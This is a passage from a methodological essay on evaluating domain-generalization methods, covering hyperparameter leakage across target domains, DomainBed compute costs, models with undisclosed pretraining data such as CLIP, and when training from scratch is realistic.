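Even with perfect control of pretraining, researchers can leak information by choosing settings that happen to suit the target. Most know not to select the final model on target accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) is typical in reserving 20% of each source domain for validation and excluding target data from training, tuning and model selection. But someone who has worked with PACS for years already knows which learning rates do well on its sketches, and can use that knowledge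 to choose the range of settings to search. Using the settings a method's inventors recommend, as Teterwak and colleagues did, can bring in the same knowledge from earlier work.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several target domains, because a single choice of settings is less likely to suit them all. To measure the effect on DomainNet and NICO++, they split each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They then compared the accuracy of settings chosen on source data with that of settings chosen on the test data. The table shows the advantage, in points, of choosing on test data when the same settings must serve one, two or three targets.

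| Target domains | One target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quick drawing, photo, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographic, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Some reduction was certain in advance. If $a_k(h)$ is the accuracy on target $k$ with settings $h$, then for any $K$ targets

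$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_h a_k(h).$$

The left side is the best average from one shared choice, and the right side is the average when each target gets its own choice. So the experiment's finding is the size of the reduction, which was between about a third and four-fifths with three targets. The reduction helps, but the 0.72 points remaining in the first row are still larger than many gaps between methods on the leaderboards.

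The average can also rise while accuracy on one target falls. In the first DomainNet group, choosing settings for all three targets together raised accuracy on photographs from 60.8% to 62.5% but lowered it on quick drawings from 11.1% to 10.8%. Accuracy on photographs varied more with the settings, so it largely determined the choice.

Each additional target leaves one fewer source domain for training. PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome have only four domains each, so Yu and colleagues still held out one at a time. Collections with many domains, such as the camera-trap images in iWildCam, are better suited to using several targets. Designers can also publish the range of settings before anyone sees a target score, or keep the target labels on a server that accepts only a few submissions.

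The revised procedure can also save enough compute for step 3. To compare one method with ERM on DomainNet, DomainBed's standard procedure trains 60 networks per method for each of six targets, or 720 in total. Yu and colleagues hold out two targets at a time and train 12 networks for each pair, so the same comparison takes 72 networks, or 216 with three sets of starting weights. The smaller search makes each score less certain, but the compute is probably better used on different starting weights than on many more runs from the same weights. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* is a recent example of the usual practice, running 20 configurations three times each from a single set of ImageNet weights.

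### When the pretraining data are secret

Step 5 is impossible for a model like OpenAI's original CLIP, because outsiders can't remove anything from its training data. Researchers can do most of the other steps without knowing what those data contain. These include measuring zero-shot accuracy, comparing several sets of weights, using new distortions and limiting selection on the target. The alignment score requires access to the model's image and text vectors, but not to its training images.

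They can also run step 5 on a model with public training data and check whether the model with secret training data behaves similarly. If Retain's gain disappears when drawings are removed from LAION, and its gains with OpenAI's CLIP are also concentrated on well-aligned drawings, the same explanation probably applies to both. This argument from analogy gets weaker the more the two models' training data differ.

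Tests of a model's behaviour give only indirect evidence of what it was trained on. Lin and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that images are OOD for models with undisclosed training data, but difficult images would cause the same drop. For language models, researchers can check whether a model recites test questions, or change the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test of the second kind, MaxxBench, in which strong performance on familiar programming tasks dropped sharply after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Such a drop suggests that the model is overfitted to the benchmark, but a model whose score doesn't drop may still have trained on the test questions.

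A benchmark that tests a model whose pretraining data is secret can still support a claim about the system, and often a cautious claim about the method, but not the claim that the target domain was new to the model.

### When training from scratch is unlike real use

Few people would train an image classifier from random weights when good pretrained ones are free. Yu and colleagues accept this objection, so they offer self-supervised weights as a compromise.

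The objection is strongest against using a ranking from scratch to decide which method to deploy, because a method that works well with CLIP but is useless without it may still be the right choice for someone who has CLIP. Step 3 trains from scratch only to test whether the gain over ERM survives when the weights hold no information about the target, so low absolute accuracy doesn't matter there. A gain that survives is good evidence that the method learns something from the source data. If the gain disappears, the method may depend on pretraining, or the network may have learned too little for any method to help. Results from weights of intermediate strength can help to tell these explanations apart.

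Training from scratch is also more realistic in some fields than in others. For example, there is no equivalent of ImageNet in common use for the vibration signals that Dong and colleagues used to diagnose faults in electric motors. For an engineer working with such data, a ranking of methods trained from random weights is closer to real conditions than a ranking of methods that start from CLIP.
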